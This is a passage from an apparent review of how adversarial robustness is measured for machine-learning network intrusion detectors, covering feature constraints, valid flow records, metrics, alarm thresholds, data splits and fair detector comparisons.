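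Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that a random forest resists FGSM and PGD on CICIDS2017 much better than a neural network. Their evidence is an accuracy of 99.80% for the forest and 81% for the network, but they describe both figures as test-set accuracy and give no ε, step count or separate score under attack. They attribute the forest's resilience to its discrete splits, which small changes rarely cross. Raj and colleagues also cite discrete splits, but to explain why their forest collapsed. Ibraheem and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked between training and test data, and that a model with only three main features may appear more robust than it is.

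Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, reaches the opposite conclusion on UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT. A TabTransformer, a neural network for tabular data, outperformed tree ensembles under attacks constrained by what traffic can look like. But the network had adversarial training, while Mukhef describes the trees only as tuned, so the network's advantage may come from its training rather than its architecture. A fairer comparison would use trees trained by a method like that of Chen and colleagues.

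## Which changes to traffic an attacker can make

Besides setting a perturbation budget, researchers have to decide which features an attacker may change. Raj and colleagues let their attacks change all 30 features, while Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of 82. Attackers in two studies with the same ε can therefore face very different tasks.

The linear detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 shows how much this matters. Its malicious flow has a score of 0.35. If $M$ is the set of features the attacker may change, the lowest score within reach is

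$$0.35 - \epsilon \sum_{i \in M} |w_i|$$

If the attacker can change all three features, the flow can evade detection at any budget above 0.1. If the attacker can't change the first feature, the remaining weights add up to 1.5 and the critical budget rises to 0.23. At ε = 0.2, the flow can therefore evade the detector in a study that leaves all three features open, but not in one that fixes the first. The number of open features is a poor guide to how hard evasion is. Fixing only the first feature protects this detector better than fixing both of the others, which raises the critical budget only to 0.175.

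### The record and the traffic behind it

An intruder sends packets, and a measuring program turns them into a flow record. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish attacks on the record from attacks on the real object behind it. A feature-space attack adds a change δ to the record $x$. A problem-space attack applies a transformation $T$ to the object $z$, here the traffic, and the measuring program φ then computes the new record:

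$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

The extra term η represents side effects, the additional changes that occur because the object must stay valid. An attacker who delays one packet by a second may only want to lengthen the flow, but the delay also changes the longest gap between packets, the average gap and the packet rate.

Working backwards from a record to the traffic is difficult because different packet sequences can give the same record, and some records correspond to no packet sequence. An attack may therefore find a successful $x + \delta$ that no packet sequence can produce.

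Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must have the means to make the change, and the altered object must still do its malicious work, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model. A flow record contains little evidence on most of these conditions. For example, if an attack halves the byte count in a record, the new record doesn't show whether the intrusion would still have worked with half the data.

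Pierazzi and colleagues experimented on Android malware, not traffic. They evaded a well-known malware detector by transplanting code from harmless apps into malicious ones, usually within minutes per app. They cite several earlier attacks that alter real network traffic, but few detector evaluations include such tests. Zaro edits records, as Raj and colleagues do, but calls attacks on the traffic itself the stronger test.

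Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, point out that confirming an altered flow is still malicious means replaying it and observing what it does, and that intrusion-detection datasets don't always include the packet captures needed for this. They instead keep every feature within the range already observed for that class of attack. For example, a denial-of-service flow may only take packet rates that other denial-of-service flows have had. This makes the altered flow more likely to still work as an attack, but it also rules out any version of the attack that the dataset doesn't contain.

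### From fixed features to identities

Most studies still alter the record, but add rules that a valid record must satisfy. The basic rule is that an attacker can change only the features it controls. Zaro assumes that an attacker controls what its own host sends and when, but not how the victim responds. The 42 features that the attacker can change include the sizes, counts and timing of the attacker's packets.

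They also include totals and rates for the whole connection. Judging by their names, 22 of the 42 features describe traffic in both directions, so they depend partly on the victim's replies. Zaro acknowledges this and argues that a narrower list could only raise the robustness scores. The longer list is therefore a cautious choice for showing that a detector is robust, but it could make a detector look more fragile than it is, which matters for results such as the 1D-CNN's 18.7% at ε = 0.5.

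Feature types also limit what an attacker can change. A flow can have 10 packets or 11, but not 10.3. If packet counts have a standard deviation of 50, a z-score budget of 0.01 allows a change of only half a packet, so no valid change is possible. Categories are even stricter, because a model usually receives the protocol as separate yes-or-no columns. A gradient step can leave a flow half TCP and half UDP, so Sheatsley and colleagues allow only complete switches from one category to another.

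A range limits the values a single feature can take. Durations can't be negative, and packet headers put a minimum on packet size. Zaro clips each feature to the range found in the training data, which is easy to apply but isn't a physical limit. An attacker can keep a connection open for longer than any in the training set, and a test that clips features this way excludes such connections.

The last group of rules ties features to one another. The minimum packet size can't exceed the mean, and bytes per second must equal bytes divided by duration. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from botnet data, where total bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. Other rules are logical, such as the rule that a UDP flow can't carry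 TCP flags.

In *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk (2024) uses a similar scheme to check the output of standard attacks. An altered record is invalid if it has a value outside its range, a yes-or-no feature that is neither 0 nor 1, an impossible category, or a broken relation between features. Relations are the hardest to check because someone has to know them first. In the survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) say that few intrusion-detection studies consider adversarial attacks, partly because such relations are hard to preserve.

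### One flow, broken and repaired

Suppose a malicious flow carries 12,000 bytes in 4 seconds, or 3,000 bytes per second. The budget lets an attacker change the total by up to 1,000 bytes, the duration by up to 1 second and the rate by up to 500 bytes per second. The detector is linear, gives the flow a score of 0.3 and raises an alarm for any score above zero. If the attacker changes only one feature, removing 1,000 bytes lowers the score by 0.2, adding 1 second lowers it by 0.3, and raising the rate by 500 bytes per second lowers it by 0.4.

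| Record | Bytes | Duration | Bytes per second | Valid? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,000 | 4 s | 3,000 | Yes | 0.30 |
| After FGSM | 11,000 | 5 s | 3,500 | No | −0.60 |
| FGSM, rate recomputed | 11,000 | 5 s | 2,200 | Yes | 0.44 |
| Best valid record in the box | 11,000 | 3.14 s | 3,500 | Yes | −0.04 |

FGSM moves each feature in the direction that lowers the detector's score, and the altered record easily evades detection. But no traffic could produce that record, because it lists a rate of 3,500 bytes per second, while 11,000 bytes in 5 seconds is 2,200 bytes per second. Recomputing the rate makes the record consistent, but the flow then scores 0.44, higher than before the attack, because its rate fell and a lower rate raises the score.

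A tester who stopped there would wrongly count the flow as safe. A search that respects the identity from the start finds a shorter flow that evades detection. Sending 11,000 bytes in 3.14 seconds loses some of the benefit of duration but gains the full benefit of a higher rate, and the score falls just below zero. Repairing a record after the attack can therefore miss real evasions that a search among valid records can find.

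The identity still prevents evasion for many flows. With these weights, an attack that doesn't enforce the identity can lower the score by 0.9, but a valid record within the budget can lower it by at most about 0.34. If the other features of a similar flow raised its score to 0.5, FGSM would produce an apparent evasion even though no valid record within the budget could evade detection.

The repaired rate is also 800 bytes per second below the original, although the budget allowed a change of only 500. Recomputing a feature can change it by more than the budget allows, so a study that repairs records should check them against the budget again afterwards.

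### An audit of perturbed flows

Zaro checked eight identities of this kind in the records produced by CICFlowMeter, the program that computes the features. All eight held for every unaltered test flow. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of altered flows broke a given identity that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. The share of flows that broke at least one identity is at least as high.

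A smaller budget barely lowered the share, which was already 74% to 81% at ε = 0.05. An identity is an exact equation, so even small independent changes to its terms break it.

Zaro then repeated the gradient attacks and SimBA, recomputing the derived features after every step. The next table compares detection with and without this recomputation. The worst case is the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks at budgets up to 0.2.

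| Detector | Worst case, no repair | Worst case, repair | SimBA at ε = 0.5, no repair | SimBA at ε = 0.5, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Most of the altered flows in the original experiment were impossible, but making them consistent hardly changed the results. At ε = 0.5, none of the differences was statistically significant over five training runs. An attack that produces mostly invalid records can therefore still give roughly the right detection rate, possibly because valid evasions exist close to the invalid ones.

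The FT-Transformer's worst-case detection fell by 1.4 points. Repair rules out some records and adds none, so a perfect search of the same box would have found equal or higher detection. But the attacks are imperfect searches, and recomputing several features at once may have produced flows they had not found before. Some repaired records may also have left the box, as in the example above. With five training runs, the drop could also be due to chance.

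The eight identities don't cover everything. Zaro notes that a record can satisfy all of them and still match no real sequence of packets.

### How much do constraints protect a detector?

Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Their method starts with every possible rule of a simple form and deletes any that a real record breaks. Suppose the data contains SSH only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over both. The surviving rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. On NSL-KDD, reduced from 41 features to 11, this left 5,330 rules.

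The attacks targeted a neural network on this data and another on a set of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the records produced by PGD broke at least one rule, and when PGD ran for more than ten steps, the share was at least 60% on both datasets. With an attack that changed one feature at a time, at most 10% of the records were invalid after ten steps. Changing fewer features leaves fewer relations to break, so the share of invalid records depends on the attack as well as the data.

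Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the invalid records with a logic solver, which could change up to a fifth of the features. Afterwards the phishing model's accuracy was up to 34 points higher than under unrestricted PGD. They conclude that constraints make a model more robust and that standard attacks overestimate the real threat, sometimes by a large margin.

The 34-point gain is weaker evidence than it appears, because Sheatsley and colleagues counted a record as correctly classified if the solver failed to repair it. On the phishing data, the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's records, which could account for the whole gain. A better search might have found valid evasions for many of these records. The one-feature attack supports this, since the solver could repair nearly all of its records.

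They also tried enforcing the rules at every step. In some cases this confined the search to small, separate regions of valid records. If an attack can't move between regions, the detector's measured accuracy will be high whether or not another region contains an evasion. A fall in attack success after adding constraints can therefore mean either that fewer evasions exist or that the search is worse at finding them. For example, TabNet withstood the gradient attack of Simonetto and colleagues but not their genetic search.

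Learned rules can also be too strict. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned them from the NSL-KDD training data alone, 1.7% of genuine test records broke them. That error is small compared with 82%, but some of the rules described how traffic usually looks rather than how it has to look. One linked certain handshake errors to connections spread over many destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from attackers probing the network. Attackers can change that behaviour, but a test that enforces the rule excludes any attack that does so.

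Attackers can sometimes meet the rules without a separate search for each record. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), which uses NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, introduced an attack that computes reusable changes, each meant to turn many records into valid adversarial examples.

### Training on invalid records

Invalid records might still be useful for training, even if they make poor tests. PGD takes much less computation than an attack that respects constraints, so Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training on PGD's records protects a detector against realistic attacks.

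Their botnet experiment used three parts of the CTU-13 dataset and a constrained attack called FENCE, which finds the feature with the largest gradient, changes it, and updates every feature tied to it. When Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the altered records against known rules, all of FENCE's records passed and none of PGD's did. FENCE took about eight times as long per record as PGD. The table gives the share of botnet records correctly classified under FENCE.

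| Botnet | Ordinary training | Training on PGD | Training on FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |

Training on the impossible records produced by PGD worked as well as training on the valid ones produced by FENCE. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two attacks. Both pushed records in nearly the same direction and changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training that fixed this weakness against PGD also fixed it against FENCE.

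The perfect scores cover only botnet records, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%. Even without an attack, the Rbot detector was poor at telling botnet from benign traffic. Given one random record of each kind, it scored the botnet record higher only about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both attacks also follow gradients, so the training may have masked the gradients instead of removing the evasions. FENCE edits records rather than the traffic itself, so this experiment did not test the detectors against altered traffic.

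In the same study's malware experiment, an attack called AIMED altered real Windows programs and ran them in an isolated environment to confirm that they still worked. A random forest detected 76.3% of the altered malware. Retraining it on records generated by PGD raised the detection rate only to 76.8%, while retraining it on programs altered by AIMED raised it to 95.2%. Using four times as many PGD records made no noticeable difference.

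Another attack, MoEvA2, produced records that passed every feature rule Dyrmishi and colleagues checked, but retraining on them left detection at only 75.8%. The size of the changes may explain more. On average, the real attack, AIMED, moved a program about 42 times as far as the distance to the nearest benign program, while the record-based attacks, PGD and MoEvA2, moved it only about 2% of that distance.

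Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and affected features. A developer needs some realistic examples to check this. The botnet result is a reason to try training on unrealistic examples first, since it takes less computation, but the malware result shows that it may not work.

### Is a larger allowed set the cautious choice?

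Critics object that unconstrained tests count impossible flows as successful attacks. Defenders of these tests reply that this errs on the safe side, because a detector that withstands every change in a box also withstands the valid ones. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a related result: if no change to the record that meets real-world constraints evades the detector, then no real attack can evade it.

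Write $R_{\text{box}}$ for robust accuracy over the whole box and $R_{\text{valid}}$ for robust accuracy over the valid records inside it. The valid records are a subset, so

$$R_{\text{box}}(\epsilon) \le R_{\text{valid}}(\epsilon)$$

The defenders are right about $R_{\text{box}}$ and $R_{\text{valid}}$, but an attack measures neither. Accuracy under an unconstrained attack, $A_{\text{box}}$, is at least as high as $R_{\text{box}}$ and can be higher or lower than $R_{\text{valid}}$.

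Letting an attack try impossible changes doesn't compensate for a poor search. If 40 of 100 flows have a valid evasion in the box and another 30 have only invalid ones, then $R_{\text{valid}}$ is 60% and $R_{\text{box}}$ is 30%. A perfect unconstrained attack would give a cautious estimate of 30%. A weak one that finds evasions for only 25 flows would give 75%, which is too high even for an attacker limited to valid changes.

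For real traffic, the figure could therefore be higher or lower than the 28.7% that Raj and colleagues measured for their CNN at ε = 0.1. It could be higher because many of the evasions may be impossible, or lower because PGD may have missed valid ones.

For proofs, however, a larger allowed set does give a cautious estimate when the result is a lower bound. Zaro's exact search gave the random forest a lower bound of 98.8% at ε = 0.5. The search didn't enforce the eight identities, so it allowed many impossible records. Enforcing them can only remove evasions from the box, so the bound still holds.

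Even then, the box has to include the changes attackers really make. The repaired flow above was valid, but its rate was outside the budget. An intruder has no reason to respect that limit, and AIMED's programs show how far a real attack can go beyond it. An unconstrained box contains impossible records and may also leave out possible ones.

The argument for caution is weakest when the aim is to rank detectors. The table compares the linear detector from the start of this section with another that has weights 0.2, −1.2 and 1 and also gives the same malicious flow a score of 0.35. It shows the budget at which the flow can evade each one.

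| Detector weights | All three features open | First feature fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.2, −1.2, 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

When an attacker can change every feature, the detector with weights 0.2, −1.2 and 1 looks more robust. If real attackers can't change the first feature, the other detector is more robust, because it relies mainly on that feature. Both unconstrained figures then understate robustness to real attackers, but by different amounts, so a buyer who compared them would choose the wrong detector.

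The measured ranking of models can change in the same way. Zaro's FT-Transformer led the 1D-CNN by 3.7 points in the worst case without repair, but trailed it by 1.1 points with repair. Results vary enough between training runs that neither ranking is secure, but a study that reported only one of the two results would not have shown that the ranking could change. The same problem appeared on a larger scale in TabularBench, where the robustness of ordinarily trained models with the rules was unrelated to their robustness without them.

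Unconstrained tests can still save work when a detector has to pass a fixed standard. If an exact search of a large enough box finds no evasion for a flow, that flow needs no constrained search. If an unconstrained attack finds an evasion, the tester has to check whether the record is valid and, if it isn't, search again among valid records.

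## What is counted: accuracy, detection rate and false alarms

Suppose a test set contains 9,000 benign and 1,000 malicious flows, and a detector flags 990 of the malicious flows and 90 of the benign ones. An attack then alters the malicious flows so that the detector misses 800 of the 990 it had caught. The table gives five scores for this attack. The detection rate is the share of malicious flows flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign flows flagged. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of benign and malicious flows labelled correctly, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes.

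| Score | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 91% |
| Detection rate | 99% | 19% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 59% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

A program that never raised an alarm would have 90% accuracy on these flows, so by accuracy the attacked detector is only one point better than no detector at all. If π is the malicious share of the test set, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

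$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi D$$

If the false alarm rate $F$ stays the same, an 80-point fall in the detection rate lowers accuracy by 80π points, where π is the share of flows that are malicious. That is 8 points here, but it would be 40 if half the flows were malicious.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* shows the same spread on real data. Across its fifteen detectors, the detection rate fell by an average of 20 points, balanced accuracy by 10 and macro-F1 by 6. For logistic regression, the attacks reduced the detection rate from 78% to 67% but left macro-F1 at 0.75.

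Macro-F1 stayed level because the study added 205,224 altered flows to the 230,879 unaltered malicious ones in the test set, but added no benign flows. False alarms therefore stayed the same while correct alarms increased, which raised precision from about 52% to 64% and offset the lower detection rate. Logistic regression detected only about 55% of the altered flows.

### Attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead, but they calculate it in different ways. Suppose a weaker detector flags 600 of 1,000 malicious flows, and an attack hides 300 of those. The success rate is 50% of the flows the detector originally flagged, or 30% of all malicious flows. A paper that counts every altered flow labelled benign would report 70%, because that count includes the 400 flows the detector missed before the attack.

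*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that also process video and text, calculates the attack success rate only over predictions that were correct before the attack, so that the model's earlier mistakes don't inflate it. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, count every altered malicious message that the detector misses. They tested detectors for the Controller Area Network (CAN), which connects the electronic units in a car. In one scenario, with forged engine-temperature readings, their neural network missed all 88 malicious messages before any attack. They report an attack success rate of 100% for this scenario and present it as evidence that gradient attacks can fully compromise the network. The rate would be undefined under *SoundBreak*'s definition, because there were no correct detections to divide by.

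Readers can sometimes check a published success rate against the detection rates. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* gives the average success rate for undefended detectors as 0.41 in its abstract and 0.56 in the body. Its detection rates imply about 0.56, which agrees with the figure in the body.

### When the attack also alters benign traffic

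Zaro's attacks alter only malicious flows, so the false-alarm rate can't change. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) does the same and mainly reports the detection rate. But Raj and colleagues attack the whole test set, including its 66,299 benign flows. Raising the loss on a benign flow pushes the detector towards a false alarm.

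An intruder who wants to stay hidden gains nothing from false alarms and usually can't alter other people's connections. But some attackers may want false alarms, because many of them can trigger needless countermeasures and lead operators to ignore the detector. This is a different attack, and Hossain and Moriano give it a separate success rate.

Their results show why papers should report the two rates separately. In a scenario where forged messages turn off a car's reverse lights, the strongest PGD attack caused false alarms on at most 0.4% of benign messages, but the detectors missed between 86% and almost 100% of the malicious ones, compared with 43–63% before the attack. About 94% of the messages in that scenario are benign, so accuracy alone would still have been high.

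### Wrong attack, right alarm

In accuracy over twelve classes, a port scan labelled as a flood also counts as an error. The wrong label may send an analyst after the wrong problem, but the attack has still been detected. *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts an attack as missed only if the detector labels it benign.

The difference is large for the CNN of Raj and colleagues. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, its accuracy was 49.5%, which means about 124,400 errors. If all of these were malicious flows labelled benign, the CNN detected only 31% of the 179,984 malicious flows. If none were, it detected all of them.

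Raj and colleagues also report that the F1 score for benign traffic fell to around 0.2, which narrows the range. Detection must have been at least about 59%, and roughly 77% to 89% of benign flows must have raised false alarms. The CNN still flagged most attacks, but it also flagged most benign traffic, because the test had altered that traffic. The attacked random forest was about as accurate as a program that labels everything benign, so it probably missed most attacks and raised few false alarms.

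### Fixed and free alarm thresholds

A detector that flags every flow has a 100% detection rate under any attack and at any perturbation budget, so it gets a perfect score on a robustness test that contains only malicious flows.

Lowering the alarm threshold has a milder version of the same effect. The linear detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 flags flows with a score above zero, and FGSM at ε = 0.12 lowered the malicious flow's score from 0.35 to −0.07. With the threshold at −0.1, the same model would still flag the altered flow, and the critical budget would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13. However, every benign flow with a score between −0.1 and 0 would also raise a false alarm.

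Combining several measures in one index doesn't fully solve this. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* proposes a Robustness Index, unrelated to Rajhans and Khawarev's. It adds balanced accuracy and macro-F1, subtracts the attack success rate, and rescales the result from 0 to 1. By this formula, a program that flagged everything in the study's test set would score about 0.58, while two of the study's trained detectors, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, score only about 0.54 and 0.37.

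Zaro instead fixes the false-alarm rate. Each detector's threshold is the score that only 1% of benign validation flows exceed, so no detector can gain robustness by raising more alarms. The validation flows come from the training pool. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that setting the threshold on the final test data would give the detector information it wouldn't have before deployment.

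Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a random malicious flow scores higher than a random benign one. The AUROC can be high even when the detector is of little use at a realistic threshold. Zaro trained an XGBoost detector without port scans and tested it on them. The AUROC was 0.949, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the detector caught only 10% of the scans. Most scans scored higher than typical benign traffic but lower than the highest-scoring 1% of it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends considering only the part of the ROC curve with a manageable false-alarm rate.

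Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. Suppose one flow in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million flows, a detector with 99% detection and 1% false alarms raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that it still applied to most machine-learning detectors. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could only lower detection of the same altered flows. Robustness measured at a 1% false-alarm rate may therefore overstate what an operator who can tolerate fewer false alarms would get.

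### Pooling flows or averaging families

Zaro's worst-case detection rates pool all malicious flows, so attack families with more flows count for more. Single-source and distributed denial-of-service attacks make up 68% of the malicious test flows, while web attacks make up 0.2%. Zaro also calculates rates that weight the six families equally. The next table gives both versions, along with results from a test on later traffic and a test on attack families left out of training. All figures are detection rates with thresholds set for 1% false alarms, and the first three columns cover attacks with perturbation budgets up to 0.2.

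| Detector | Worst case, pooled | Worst case, families equal | Worst case, later traffic | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 84.7% | 80.3% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 88.4% | Not run | 22.8% |

Weighting each family equally lowers both neural detectors' scores by 6.2 points, because they are least robust on botnet traffic and web attacks. Part of the drop may also come from how the adversarial attack is chosen. The equal-weight version averages the results of the most damaging attack for each family, while the pooled version uses one attack for all families.

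Both averages are valid. The pooled figure is the share of this test set's malicious flows that the detector catches, so it depends on the mix of attack types, which reflects how the dataset's creators ran their attacks. The equal-weight figure doesn't depend on that mix, but it is noisier. With only 32 web attacks per training run, missing one of them lowers the figure by half a point.

### Random and time-based splits

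Zaro's main experiment splits flows at random into training and test sets. Flows from one attack session can have almost identical statistics, so the detector may be tested on near-copies of its training data. Zaro therefore repeats the experiment, training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and testing on the latest 30%.

The 1D-CNN's worst-case detection fell from 90.9% to 80.3%. Some of this drop is unrelated to the attacks, because detection of unaltered malicious flows also fell, from 99.9% to 96.2%. But the attacks also became more effective, lowering detection by about 16 points instead of 9. The false-alarm rate on later benign traffic rose from 1% to 1.6%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate could only reduce detection further, so 80.3% slightly overstates worst-case detection at that rate. The tree ensembles lost less than two points, though this test did not include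 the tree-aware search.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found an effect of similar size without any attack. It compared random splitting with a split that keeps each recording of traffic entirely in the training or test set. For a tree ensemble trained without identifying features, random splitting raised the detection rate from 79.7% to 93.7%. Macro-F1 stayed at about 88%, so that score alone would not have shown the difference.

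The way data is split into training and test sets also determines what the test measures. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) uses a time-based split to test whether a detector works on later traffic, and a split by conversation to test whether it works on connections it hasn't seen. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for industrial control systems, notes that even with a time-based split, information can leak from test to training data if researchers rescale features using the whole dataset or set thresholds on the test data.

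### Training runs and small samples

Zaro's five training runs used different random seeds, which changed the data split, the sampled flows and the network's starting weights. Under SimBA at ε = 0.5, the 1D-CNN's detection rate ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across the five runs, and a study with a single run could have reported any figure in that range. Testing more flows would hardly have narrowed that range, because the sampling error from testing 2,253 flows is less than one percentage point.

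At ε = 0.2, the 95% confidence intervals for the FT-Transformer (94.6 ± 5.4) and the 1D-CNN (90.9 ± 2.9) overlap, so it is uncertain which model has the higher value. Raj and colleagues used one fixed seed and give no indication of how much retraining the CNN or LSTM would change the results.

Slow attacks and validity rules can also leave very few altered examples. In the engine-temperature scenario, Hossain and Moriano's success rates come from six altered messages. If a detector missed four of the six, the reported attack success rate is 66.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%.

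### Attacks absent from training

All of these robustness scores are for altered versions of attacks that the detector learned in training. To test detection of new attacks, Zaro retrained each detector six times, leaving out one attack family each time, and measured how much of the missing family the detector caught at the same 1% false-alarm setting.

The FT-Transformer kept a detection rate of 94.6% under perturbation, but on average it detected only 22.8% of flows from families absent from training. When families are weighted equally in both tests, the detection rates are still far apart, at 88.4% and 22.8%. Random forest and XGBoost had the same robustness score, 99.7%, but random forest detected almost twice as much of the traffic from unseen families.

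A perturbed flow stays close to the kind of attack the detector was trained on, while a new family may look quite different. All four detectors caught unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, plausibly because these resemble the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data. Results for other families could vary between training runs. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four.

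## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Ennaji and colleagues point out that findings on machine-learning detectors are hard to compare because studies use different datasets, metrics and settings. Their survey proposes common guidelines, which stress adaptive attacks. The settings that define what is being measured must be the same for both detectors, but using identical attack settings can make the comparison unfair, because settings that work well against one detector may work badly against another.

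### The same question for both detectors

The question consists of the test flows, the allowed set, the attacker's knowledge, the alarm threshold and the metric.

Both detectors should be tested on the same malicious flows, including any that one of them missed before the attack. Suppose one detector flags 95 of 100 malicious flows and an attack hides 19 of those, while another flags 60 and the attack hides 6. The attack success rates are 20% and 10%, which makes the second detector look better, but the first still catches 76 flows and the second only 54. The detectors should also be trained on the same flows, so that near-copies of the test data don't give one an advantage over the other.

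An attacker who knows both detectors equally well won't usually send them the same altered flows. If a tester computes the altered flows on one detector and reuses them on the other, the attack is white-box for the first and a transfer attack for the second.

The alarm thresholds should give both detectors the same false-alarm rate on the same benign validation flows. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a framework for proving how far traffic can change without changing a classifier's label, took a similar precaution. It compared versions of Kitsune, a detector built from small networks called autoencoders, which learn to reproduce benign traffic and reproduce other traffic badly. It set each version's threshold to give an F1 score of about 0.98. The average proven distance was then 4.55 with two autoencoders and 0.46 with 32. Moving the threshold also changes this distance, so without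 matched F1 scores the comparison would have mixed the effect of the threshold with that of the number of autoencoders. Fixing the false-alarm rate directly is stricter, because two detectors with equal F1 can still have different false-alarm rates.

### Limits in raw units

With the flow durations used earlier, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 3 seconds on a z-scored detector and 12 seconds on a min-max-scaled one. In general, if one unit on a detector's scale equals $s_i$ raw units of feature $i$, a budget of ε allows a raw change of $\epsilon s_i$.

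The tester should therefore choose a raw limit $\Delta_i$ for each feature, based on what the attacker can do, and convert it for each detector:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_i}$$

A limit of 3 seconds becomes 0.1 for the detector with z-scored inputs and 0.025 for the one with min-max scaling. For a detector with log-scaled inputs, the converted limit varies from flow to flow, so the tester has to convert the lowest and highest permitted values for each flow.

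An easier method is to treat the rescaling as the detector's first layer and run the attack on the raw record. The attack can then measure each change as a fraction of that feature's limit, from −1 to 1, so a step of 0.25 is a quarter of the limit for every feature and every detector. Under the maximum norm, FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, and rescaling a feature by a positive factor doesn't change those signs.

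Two detectors that both use z-scores can still have different allowed sets, because each team calculates standard deviations from its own training data. If one team removes outliers and its standard deviation for duration drops from 30 seconds to 10, the same ε permits only a third as much change in duration.

The detectors may also use different features. Suppose only one of them receives bytes per second. The attacker changes bytes and duration, and the tester recomputes the rate from them for that detector. If the attack could also change the rate independently, that detector alone would face inputs that no real attacker could produce.

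### Three policies for the attack

A tester can compare two detectors by using the same attack settings on both, allowing the attacker the same effort against each, or tuning the attack separately for each detector until the attack converges.

Suppose an attacker can move two features of a malicious flow by up to 0.1 each, in either direction. Call the changes $u$ and $v$. A linear detector gives the altered flow a score of $0.15 - u - v$, while a curved detector gives it

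$$0.15 - u - 16\,(u - 0.0375)\,v$$

Both detectors raise an alarm when the score is above zero. The lowest score in the box is −0.05 for both, at $u = v = 0.1$, so the flow can evade either one.

Against the linear detector, PGD raises both features at every step. Against the curved one, raising the second feature, $v$, helps the attack only once $u$ has passed 0.0375. Before that, the slope in $v$ has the opposite sign, so PGD lowers $v$ for four steps and then has to raise it again. The table gives the scores for steps of 0.01.

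| Steps | Linear detector | Curved detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 14 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 18 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If every malicious flow were like this one, a ten-step attack would give a detection rate of 0% for the linear detector and 100% for the curved one. The worst-case rate is 0% for both. The curved detector is only harder to optimise against, and an attack with eight more steps evades it too.

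Testing detectors with identical settings therefore shows which one better withstands one particular attack procedure. This is useful for checking whether an update has weakened a detector, or for screening many models with little compute. TabularBench, the public benchmark that includes botnet traffic, uses identical settings, although its standard search was too short for some of the botnet models.

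Comparing detectors at equal attack effort shows which one takes more effort to evade. This matters when effort limits the attacker. An intruder who can only send traffic and watch the result may have 200 attempts before someone notices, so a detector that takes 2,000 queries to evade would offer real protection. The tester should count every query, including failed ones.

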